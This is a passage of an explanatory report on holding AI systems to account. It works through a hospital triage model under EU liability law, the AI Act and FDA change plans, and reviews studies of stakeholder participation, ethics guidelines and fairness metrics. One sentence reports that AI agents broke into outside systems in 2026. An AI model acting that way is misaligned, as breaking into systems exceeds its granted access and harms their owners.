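The man might also sue the hospital, for example because it did not train the nurse it left to supervise the model. Product liability would not help him, because the hospital did not make the model, so he would have to prove fault under national law.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, the directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causality. Roughly, if the man had proved that the hospital neglected its duty to supervise the model, he would not have had to prove how that neglect led to his low priority.

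The Commission announced plans in February 2025 to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The European Parliament's consumer protection committee had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

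The dispute returned after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Her reply does not address the concern about victims, because the Act lets regulators fine a company but gives an injured person no right to compensation.

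Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new law to cover testing and development as well. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have drawn attention to harm caused before a system's commercial release. Product liability leaves a gap here because a manufacturer can escape it by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

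### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates what companies do before anyone is harmed. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients.

Before release, the provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, ensure that it logs events automatically and check that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and warn the provider about risks. It must also have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee the system. A hospital that assigned an untrained nurse to oversee the model would be in breach even if the model worked correctly.

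Giving each organisation its own tasks is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other's. A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the hospital retrained the triage model on its own patients' data without the provider's involvement, it might become the provider of the resulting version.

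Patients have a smaller role. The Act encourages developers to involve stakeholders but mostly does not require it. However, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The hospital could tell the man that the nurse saw the model's low priority rating and accepted it, but it might be able to tell him little about why the model gave that rating.

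None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The deadlines are now in 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
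| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A triage model that is also a medical device could belong in both rows. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* adds that the Commission may limit how far the Act applies where a sector's own laws contain similar requirements for AI. The delay also temporarily weakens product liability, because a claimant can establish a presumption of defect by showing a breach of a mandatory safety requirement, but not of a duty that does not yet apply.

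### Approving changes before they happen

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation.

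Without that exemption, the provider of the triage model might need 52 assessments a year. How well the exemption controls later versions depends largely on how specific the plan is. A plan that says only "We will retrain the model every week on recent records" doesn't specify how well each version must perform. A useful plan would also set a limit on missed heart attacks, require enough test patients to check whether a version meets it, and specify what happens to a version that fails. For many of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Unless medical-device law requires an outside assessor, the plan might go unexamined by anyone else until a regulator asks for it. Some US state laws raise a similar problem because they require the largest AI developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers have written themselves.

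The Act separately requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the triage model gives low priorities to women with unusual symptoms of a heart attack. They wait longer, and some go home undiagnosed, with records that show no heart attack. Next week's version learns from those records that such patients are low-risk. The rule addresses a real danger of weekly retraining, but "as far as possible" gives inspectors no measurable threshold.

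The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, examines planned changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission again before it makes a significant change to an approved device. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In guidance completed in December 2024, the agency asks for three things:

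- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the performance each version must reach
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A plan for the triage model might allow weekly retraining on records from the same group of hospitals, provided each new version misses no more heart attacks than the approved one. The developer could not release a version that failed this test under the plan, and would need a new application to extend the model to children. The FDA's reviewers would see these criteria before the first update and could reject them as too loose. But they would be approving a method for producing versions they had not seen, so a failure that nobody thought to test for could go undetected every week.

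### The triage model under three sets of rules

Suppose the provider sells the model in Europe and the United States in 2029, when all the EU duties apply, and suppose the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The three sets of rules fill the five blanks as follows.

| Blank | Product liability | AI Act | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Filled: provider | Filled: provider and hospital, for separate tasks | Filled: provider |
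| To whom | Filled: injured patient, in court | Filled: national regulator | Filled: FDA |
| For what | Filled: harm from a defect, including one that an update introduced | Mostly filled: testing, logging, oversight and unplanned changes | Filled: keeping each change within the plan |
| By what standard | Open: the safety the public is entitled to expect | Mostly open: an "appropriate" level of accuracy | Filled for each device, if the plan has precise criteria |
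| With what consequence | Filled: compensation | Filled: fines or removal from the market | Filled: new application or enforcement action |

Legislators had little trouble specifying the actor, the forum and the consequence, even for a system that changes every week, but setting the standard is harder. The FDA's approach comes closest to doing so because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on criteria for one device and one use. However, its plan creates no duties for the hospital or the nurse, so a safe update could still reach a ward where nobody has time to question the model's output.

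### A hiring law that employers could apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a binding rule can fail because of a gap in its scope. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants, and the city can fine those that do not.

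In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's score must outweigh or override the other criteria. Each employer decides whether its own use meets that test and does not have to publish its reasoning. An employer without an audit might therefore have no such tool, have one it considers outside the law, or be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

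Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, where the ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have concluded that the law did not apply to them and published nothing. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and go on using the tool. It also requires only one audit a year, however often the supplier retrains the model.

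Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

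The city could require every employer that uses automated hiring software to file a short explanation of whether the law covers it and why. An inspector could then check the reasons, and an employer that filed nothing would be in breach.

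## Studies of stakeholder input in AI development

New York City's hiring law let each employer decide whether the law applied to it. A policy that requires an organisation to consult stakeholders usually leaves the organisation even more freedom, because it can choose whom to ask, when, about what, and what to do with the answers. The hospital in the triage example could truthfully say it had consulted stakeholders after inviting nurses and former patients to help decide whether to buy the model. It could say the same after asking ten nurses, a week before launch, whether low priorities should appear in green or blue.

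### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 95 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and member states to help organisations draw up voluntary codes of conduct. These codes can include "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" in the design of AI systems. A recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives examples of whom to involve "as appropriate", such as trade unions, academics and consumer organisations, but neither provision requires a company to involve anyone.

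The Act comes closer to requiring stakeholder input in its rules on fundamental rights impact assessments. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers will have to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using them. Under *Recital 96*, these organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" in the assessment "where appropriate", including representatives of the groups likely to be affected. A public hospital would therefore have to do the assessment but could do it without consulting patients.

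The European Parliament had wanted more consultation. Its amendments of June 2023 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) would have required all but smaller companies to involve representatives of the people affected "to best extent possible" and to allow six weeks for replies. This would have settled when to ask and, roughly, whom, but a hospital could still have read the replies and changed nothing.

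EU data protection law already uses the phrase "where appropriate" to qualify a duty to consult people about risky uses of their data. In a legal opinion on the draft AI Act, AWO (2023) argued that nobody had defined the phrase, "stripping the requirement of any practically enforceable meaning". ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to the new assessments and wants the Commission to consult the public on the official assessment questionnaire. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, offers deployers a participatory procedure in the meantime.

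### Consultation and a share in the decision

In the 1960s, US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods called for "citizen participation", a similarly vague term that officials used for almost anything. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, sorted what officials called participation into eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), ranked by how much power citizens had over the result. The right-hand column below applies the rungs to the triage model.

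| Rung | What citizens get | A version for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A seat on a board that exists to win support | Patients appear in a brochure as "advisers" |
| 2. Therapy | Help with their supposed failings | Patients attend a class on describing symptoms |
| 3. Informing | Information, with no channel for a reply | A leaflet in the waiting room |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give their opinion | A patient survey |
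| 5. Placation | A chance to advise, while others decide | Two patients on a committee of ten |
| 6. Partnership | Power to negotiate | The hospital and a patients' group must agree on a limit for missed heart attacks |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the votes | Patients hold most seats on the committee that approves updates |
| 8. Citizen control | Full management | A patients' organisation runs the triage service |

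Arnstein calls rungs 1 and 2 non-participation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, and the rest citizen power. In her example of therapy, a young doctor at a hospital emergency clinic in Pennsylvania sent a father and his sick baby away, advising only sugar water. Pneumonia and dehydration killed the child the same afternoon. When the father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, the board invited him to child care classes and promised that someone would telephone the hospital's director, but it did not investigate the hospital.

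Arnstein considers consultation a sham unless officials combine it with a stronger form of participation, because consultation alone does not assure citizens that anyone will take their views into account. The choice of questions can also determine the answers. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women did not know what else they could have asked for. Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A patient survey about the triage model would have the same defect if it asked only how the screen should display priorities.

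One of her own cases shows that consultation can work. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents improved the plan without having a vote, but the change depended on the planners' willingness to listen, which residents elsewhere could not count on.

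Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative and acknowledged that it simplifies. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. Poor communities also had trouble organising groups that were representative and accountable to the people they spoke for. A high rung therefore does not guarantee a fair result. If patients controlled the committee that approves updates, the seats might go to retired people with time for meetings, and patients who do not speak the doctors' language might have no one to represent them.

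In her account, the housing department required cities to give citizens "clear and direct access to the decision-making process", and many mayors correctly saw that this loose wording did not oblige them to give citizens a vote. A hospital's lawyers could likewise interpret "where appropriate" narrowly.

### Three groups, three options and no winner

A hospital that sincerely wants to follow its stakeholders' wishes may find that they have no single wish to follow. Suppose the provider can build the triage model in three ways:

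- The cautious version sends anyone who might be having a heart attack straight to a doctor, so it raises many false alarms.
- The simple version uses a short points system that a nurse can check by hand, at some cost in accuracy.
- The fast version keeps the average waiting time as short as possible.

The hospital asks patients, nurses and managers to rank them, and gives each group one vote.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
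|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Cautious | Simple | Fast |
| Nurses | Simple | Fast | Cautious |
| Managers | Fast | Cautious | Simple |

Each group's ranking is reasonable. Patients most fear a missed emergency and like the idea of a nurse checking the result. Nurses want to understand the priorities and dread too many false alarms. Managers have a waiting-time target to meet, but they would rather pay for false alarms than defend an inaccurate model in court.

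Patients and managers prefer the cautious version to the simple one, patients and nurses prefer the simple version to the fast one, and nurses and managers prefer the fast version to the cautious one. Each comparison is decided by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever version the hospital picks, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

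Counting first choices does not help, because each version has one. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second also produces a three-way tie. The hospital could hold two votes in a row, but then the order decides the result. If it starts with simple against fast, simple wins and then loses to cautious. If it starts with cautious against simple, fast wins the final vote, and if it starts with fast against cautious, simple wins. The version held back for the second vote always wins, so a manager who knew the rankings could get any result by choosing the order.

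Three groups can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce such a circle. In the other 204, one option beats each of the others. Discussion might also change a group's ranking, for example if the managers learned that the simple version was nearly as accurate as the cautious one. Even then, the hospital would have to decide whether each group should have one vote. If it counted individuals instead, thousands of patients would outvote a few dozen nurses. The hospital can learn what each group prefers by consulting them, but somebody still has to choose the voting rule and answer for that choice.

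### What guidance asks for and what practitioners report

Companies consulted people about software long before there was guidance on responsible AI. For example, designers commonly watch users try out a prototype. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) asked in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* whether such practices already achieve the goals for stakeholder input set out in that guidance.

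They began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, Amnesty International and the EU's expert group on AI. They excluded guidance from companies because they wanted to compare non-commercial aims with commercial practice. The organisations recommended stakeholder input for five main reasons:

- to rebalance the power to make decisions (26 organisations)
- to understand the setting in which people will use a system (26)
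- to anticipate risks (22)
- to increase public understanding and trust (16)
- to let the public scrutinise and monitor systems (15).

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI. Most questions were about one system that each person had worked on, to get reports of actual practice instead of ideals. Respondents could give several motives for involving stakeholders. The most common were to understand stakeholders' needs (58 per cent) or concerns (52 per cent), to make the system more usable (48 per cent) and to meet customers' expectations (41 per cent). Only 11 per cent said they wanted to give agency to the people affected, a motive close to the one that 26 of the 29 organisations gave.

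Respondents mostly involved the people who would use the system. Ordinary product testing tends to miss the two groups in the table. For each group, the last column counts only respondents who expected their system to affect it.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affected it | Respondents who involved it | Share involving it where they expected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% | 14% |
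| General public | 28% | 4% | 8% |

Of the 42 respondents who reported that their system affected non-users, only 6 (one in seven) involved them. Another 8 respondents involved non-users but did not report that their system affected them. Dividing 11 by 32 therefore overstates the share, at about a third.

Kallina and colleagues tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. They conclude that involvement did not depend on impact, but the numbers are too small to support that firmly. For the general public, the comparison is between 3 of 37 respondents and 2 of 93, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, these respondents seldom involved affected outsiders, even when they knew such people existed.

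In the survey, the most common methods of getting input from outsiders were prototype testing (42 per cent) and usability testing (41 per cent), which usually happen after the company has decided what the system is for. Eight of the ten practitioners whom the researchers interviewed at length said that most outside input came late. None of the ten described setting a system's objective together with its users or the people it affected, and nearly all said that their own managers or the customer's had set it. Three had used outside input to check whether an objective was worth pursuing.

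Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between stakeholders' views and their organisation's commercial interests. One reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said that getting colleagues to act on the results of stakeholder input was a major difficulty.

The sample limits how far these figures apply. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the rest mainly through their own online networks. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. Of the respondents, 82 per cent were men, 84 per cent lived in Europe and more than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. The ten interviewees were volunteers from the survey, and nine were men.

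The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it. That would make the percentages too high for the industry as a whole. The respondents' inexperience could make them too low, because a junior programmer might not know that executives had met patients' groups a year earlier. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but only a very large bias could hide a widespread practice of giving affected outsiders a say.

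An earlier interview study by Groves and colleagues, as Kallina and colleagues summarise it, had broadly similar findings. Its participants worked in industry and favoured public participation. They knew what good practice looked like but rarely saw it, and they often blamed the time and money it required.

Law may change these incentives. In the survey, 59 per cent of respondents in regulated industries involved their company's legal or compliance team, compared with 29 per cent elsewhere. These respondents also involved affected non-users more often (17 per cent compared with 5), but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kallina and colleagues propose a mandatory assessment at the start of a project, in which the company reports how it agreed the system's objective with the people affected. This would be much more specific than the recital's "where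 appropriate", and a regulator could at least check whether the report exists.

### Projects that call themselves participatory

University researchers have fewer customers to please, and some aim to share decisions with the people their systems affect. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods, interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, and sorted the projects by four questions.

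| Question | Findings in the 80 projects |
|---|---|
| Why involve people? | All 80 wanted a better user experience, and 8 wanted participants to shape the system's scope and purpose |
| What could participants influence? | The user interface in all 80, the model itself in 8, and whether to use AI in none |
| Who took part? | Project leads chose the participants in 74, and 3 involved community members throughout the project |
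| How did they take part? | 68 gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, and 57 of these did so only once |

The projects that sought input on the model itself let participants comment on things such as which features it should use, what it should optimize for or where to set the decision threshold. In the triage case, that would mean asking patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack. The answer would affect them far more than the design of the screen would.

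The researchers found no project that let participants reject AI, partly because of how they built their sample. They collected papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants had turned AI down would probably not have produced such a paper. So the review cannot show that communities never get this choice. Its other counts probably overstate how participatory the field is, since these were published projects whose authors chose to present them as participatory. Corbett and colleagues placed recent academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder and, according to Kallina and colleagues, similarly found that participants gave input without having much power.

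The researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues often wanted to do more. One said that "participatory" frequently meant two hours of someone's time. Another started with the people who were easiest to contact and regretted leaving out those the system was supposed to benefit. Academics described pressure to publish quickly and fit projects into a single semester, which leaves little time to build relationships with a community.

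Some projects used proxies to deal with the shortage of time. In one, selected participants trained models to make allocation decisions in their place, because they could not vote a hundred times a day. Other researchers have used language models to generate the opinions of imaginary users. A hospital could use a model of patients' preferences to judge each weekly update within minutes. But the model would be a second opaque system, and the hospital would need to ask patients from time to time whether it still represented them.

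### A constitution from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether public input could change a language model's behaviour. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had written the existing constitution for its Claude models, so the experiment let members of the public write an alternative.

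The process had five steps:

1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and then added statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes in all.
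3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements, which reduced 1,127 statements to 275.
4. They selected the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training.
5. They trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same.

To measure breadth of support, the researchers used software that sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two groups. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

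score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 90 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B agree with a statement. About 73 per cent of all participants then agree with it, but its score is only 0.36. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each.

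*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But a principle needed much more than a simple majority to pass, and the larger group could not impose one that the smaller group rejected. The criticism still holds for minorities too small to show up as a separate group. If 5 per cent of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily, even if the objectors were the people it affected most.

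The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

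The models also differed in conversation. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The researchers wrote such questions to bring out differences, so the answers don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

This is good evidence that public input can alter a model, because the researchers changed only the constitution. But they trained only one model on each constitution, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that another pair might show a larger or smaller difference in bias. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a given principle.

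Participants also did not vote on what the model should do when two principles conflict. They judged each statement separately, so their votes could not form a cycle as the rankings of the three triage models did. But training still required trade-offs between principles. If one principle favours a friendly answer and another a blunt but accurate one, the model has to strike a balance that no participant chose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

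The participants supplied the ideas, and their votes helped determine which ones were kept. The researchers decided nearly everything else, including whom to ask, which 21 statements to show first, what counted as irrelevant and how to word the result. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They gave reasons for these choices and published the data so outsiders can check them.

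The researchers excluded some statements for technical reasons. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because rewriting a constitution cannot give a model the ability to report anything. That was sensible for the experiment, but it meant that participants could influence how the model answered and not what Anthropic builds around it. They also had no power over whether the company would release the model.

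### Whether weak input is better than none

Critics of participation in AI object mainly that participants get less power than the word implies. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Sloane and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, according to Delgado and colleagues. People who label training data, for example, take part in building a system but usually have no say in what it does. Birhane and colleagues separate projects that use participation to improve an algorithm's performance from those that use it to improve the process or to explore a problem together. They add that there is no agreed minimum standard for judging such projects.

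The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses participation to look responsible. It recommends discussing who holds power, not only who took part. Cooper and colleagues have a more specific version of the same worry, that a provider could shift blame onto the patients it had consulted.

Defenders of limited participation reply that full participation is an impossible standard. One of the researchers in Delgado and colleagues' study said that participants who joined in every decision would have no life of their own, and that two hours of their time was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues call this picture a straw man, because sharing important decisions does not mean sharing every decision. They also do not insist that stakeholders should own every project. Participation does take time away from people's other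 work. A woman in Arnstein's article complained that the interviewer earned $3 an hour doing surveys while her own washing did not get done.

Stakeholder input is better than nothing when it improves a decision and doesn't displace a stronger safeguard. The Denver residents' advice meets both conditions, as does the experiment with the public's constitution, on a smaller scale. A patient survey doesn't meet them when a company uses it to justify avoiding an independent audit, or cites it in court to show that patients accepted the risk. Critics and defenders of stakeholder input could both be right about different projects, and published accounts seldom contain enough detail to tell which kind of project they describe.

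A hospital could easily show how consultation affected its decisions. Before consulting anyone, it would publish its provisional decision, such as a limit of two missed heart attacks in every thousand. Afterwards, it would publish what people said, what it changed and why it rejected the other suggestions. If the limit stayed the same through ten consultations, patients would have reason to doubt that the hospital was listening. The hospital might have chosen well from the start, but patients could still challenge its stated reasons.

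### Input into a system that keeps changing

Most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed consulted stakeholders only once. A single consultation suits a bridge, which changes little after it is built, better than a hospital triage model that is updated every week. Patients who commented on the version installed in January would not have been consulted about the version running in June, which may triage women with unusual symptoms differently.

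The EU's expert group on AI recommended in its 2019 guidelines that developers collect "regular feedback even after deployment". Kallina and colleagues, who quote this recommendation, also want stakeholder input to continue through testing, monitoring and auditing.

Patients could help set the limits that every version must meet and decide which changes are large enough to require a new discussion, since they could not sensibly review 52 versions a year. A panel might ask for separate figures on missed heart attacks in women and men, and meet every three months to question the provider about the results. The panel would be a forum in Bovens's sense if it could also have the model suspended, but would be on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder if it could only comment.

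Since few patients would know to complain about the model, the hospital would also have to search its own records for missed emergencies and report them to the panel.

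## What ethical guidelines say, and the arguments about their use

A hospital can find plenty of written advice on using its triage model ethically. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* analyses eight guidelines for AI in healthcare, ranging from two pages to the World Health Organization's 114, and many more cover AI in general. Most name similar values, but critics and defenders disagree about whether that similarity is of any use.

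### Three surveys of the texts

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) collected 200 guideline documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* and dated 129 of them to the years 2017 to 2019, including 61 to 2018. Two smaller surveys, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *Artificial Intelligence* and Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, came out in 2019. Hagendorff compared 21 guidelines in a preprint and 22 in the published version. The percentages for the published version come from a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

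| Survey | Documents | How the researchers chose them | Most common themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | A broad search for principles and guidelines | Transparency (87%), justice and fairness (81%), avoiding harm (71%), responsibility (71%), privacy (56%) |
| Hagendorff | 22 | General guidelines with international influence | Privacy (82%), fairness (82%), accountability (77%), transparency (73%), safety (73%) |
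| Corrêa and colleagues | 200, from 37 countries | Two public collections and web searches, in five languages | Much the same, with reliability and safety at 78% |

Three teams chose their documents differently but found similar themes, so the overlap is unlikely to result from how they made their selections. The agreement is still weaker than it seems, because no principle appeared in all 84 of Jobin and colleagues' documents, and the documents are not independent. Five of the 21 in Hagendorff's preprint, for example, came from two organisations. Most of the documents came from rich countries, and Corrêa and colleagues found only one from Africa, which they attribute partly to their own search methods.

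The researchers also created some of the agreement among the guidelines by grouping different terms under one heading. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under "responsibility" if it mentioned responsibility, accountability, liability or acting with integrity. A company that promised to act with integrity and a regulator that wanted strict liability would both have added one to the total.

Few of the documents would help the hospital decide who should answer for the man's low priority. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely define responsibility or accountability, and that they assign them to different actors, such as developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Corrêa and colleagues found some that extend them to users and even to algorithms. Of the 200 documents, 132 name no individual authors. Only two of the guidelines in Hagendorff's preprint discuss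 protecting whistleblowers, who are often best placed to tell a forum what went wrong.

Almost all of the 200 documents set out norms, but only 2 per cent offer practical tools for following them, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or a method for reducing bias. About 98 per cent contain non-binding guidance, and 4.5 per cent propose binding rules (a document could do both).

### What "fair" means for chest pain

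The word "fairness" can have different meanings in different guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues quote one document in which it means that AI provides economic opportunities for all, and another in which it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. Jobin and colleagues found "justice" used to mean unbiased data, a diverse workforce, a right to appeal and fair access to the benefits of AI.

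A hospital that decides to treat men and women equally still has to choose how to measure equality. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women arrive with chest pain, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women are having heart attacks. The model gives high priority to 90 per cent of the patients who are having heart attacks and, wrongly, to 10 per cent of those who are not.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks given a high priority | 180 of 200 | 90 of 100 |
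| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| All high priorities | 260 | 180 |
| High priorities that are correct | 69% | 50% |

The model makes errors at the same rate for both sexes, which meets one reasonable definition of fairness. But a high-priority rating is correct for 69 per cent of the men who receive one and only 50 per cent of the women. Nurses might learn to take high-priority ratings less seriously for women.

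The provider could fix that by requiring stronger evidence before the model gives a woman a high priority. The model might then catch 80 of the women's heart attacks and raise 36 false alarms, so that 69 per cent of their high priorities would be correct too. But it would miss 20 per cent of women's heart attacks, compared with 10 per cent of men's. Under another definition of fairness, the same share of each sex would go straight to a doctor. That group would include 260 women, and at least 160 of them would not be having a heart attack, which is twice the number of false alarms among the men.

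Better engineering would not remove this conflict unless it removed the false alarms altogether. If p is the share of patients having heart attacks, s the share of those heart attacks that the model catches and f the share of other patients it wrongly sends ahead, then the share of high priorities that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If s and f are the same for both sexes but p differs, this share must differ too, as long as the model catches some heart attacks and raises some false alarms. A provider can therefore satisfy one definition, breach another and truthfully tell the hospital that its model is fair. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Chatham House, a London policy institute, made the related point that it is hard for lawmakers to draw a measurable, enforceable line between acceptable and unacceptable bias.

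### The comparison with medicine

Medical ethics has worked reasonably well even though its principles are vague. Doctors have long used four: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Many AI guidelines resemble these, but Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance is misleading because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

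Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals also face financial pressure, but notes that strict rules limit how they may respond.

**Professional history.** Doctors have had centuries to work out what good practice is, and have often revised their standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable history. They may also never see the people their decisions harm.

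Doctors have proven methods for applying principles to patients, including ethics committees, professional boards and a stock of earlier cases. Each step from "be fair" to a particular threshold for chest pain is a new decision that needs its own justification, even when people agree on the principle. Researchers have methods for building values into software, but have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

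A negligent doctor can be sued and lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can generally keep working.

Guidelines addressed to "everyone involved" obscure the difference between the nurse who accepts the triage model's low priority and the engineer who set its threshold. The nurse belongs to a profession with a duty to the patient and a body that can discipline her. The engineer usually has neither, although his decision affects far more patients.

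Mittelstadt shows that medicine has all four supports, but not that principles need all four to work. Aircraft manufacturers also answer to shareholders, and their engineers have no personal relationship with passengers, yet strict certification and investigation have made flying very safe. This suggests that legal accountability can largely make up for the lack of other supports. Mittelstadt partly agrees, writing that a principled approach could count as successful if it led to regulation that put the vital interests of users and affected people first.

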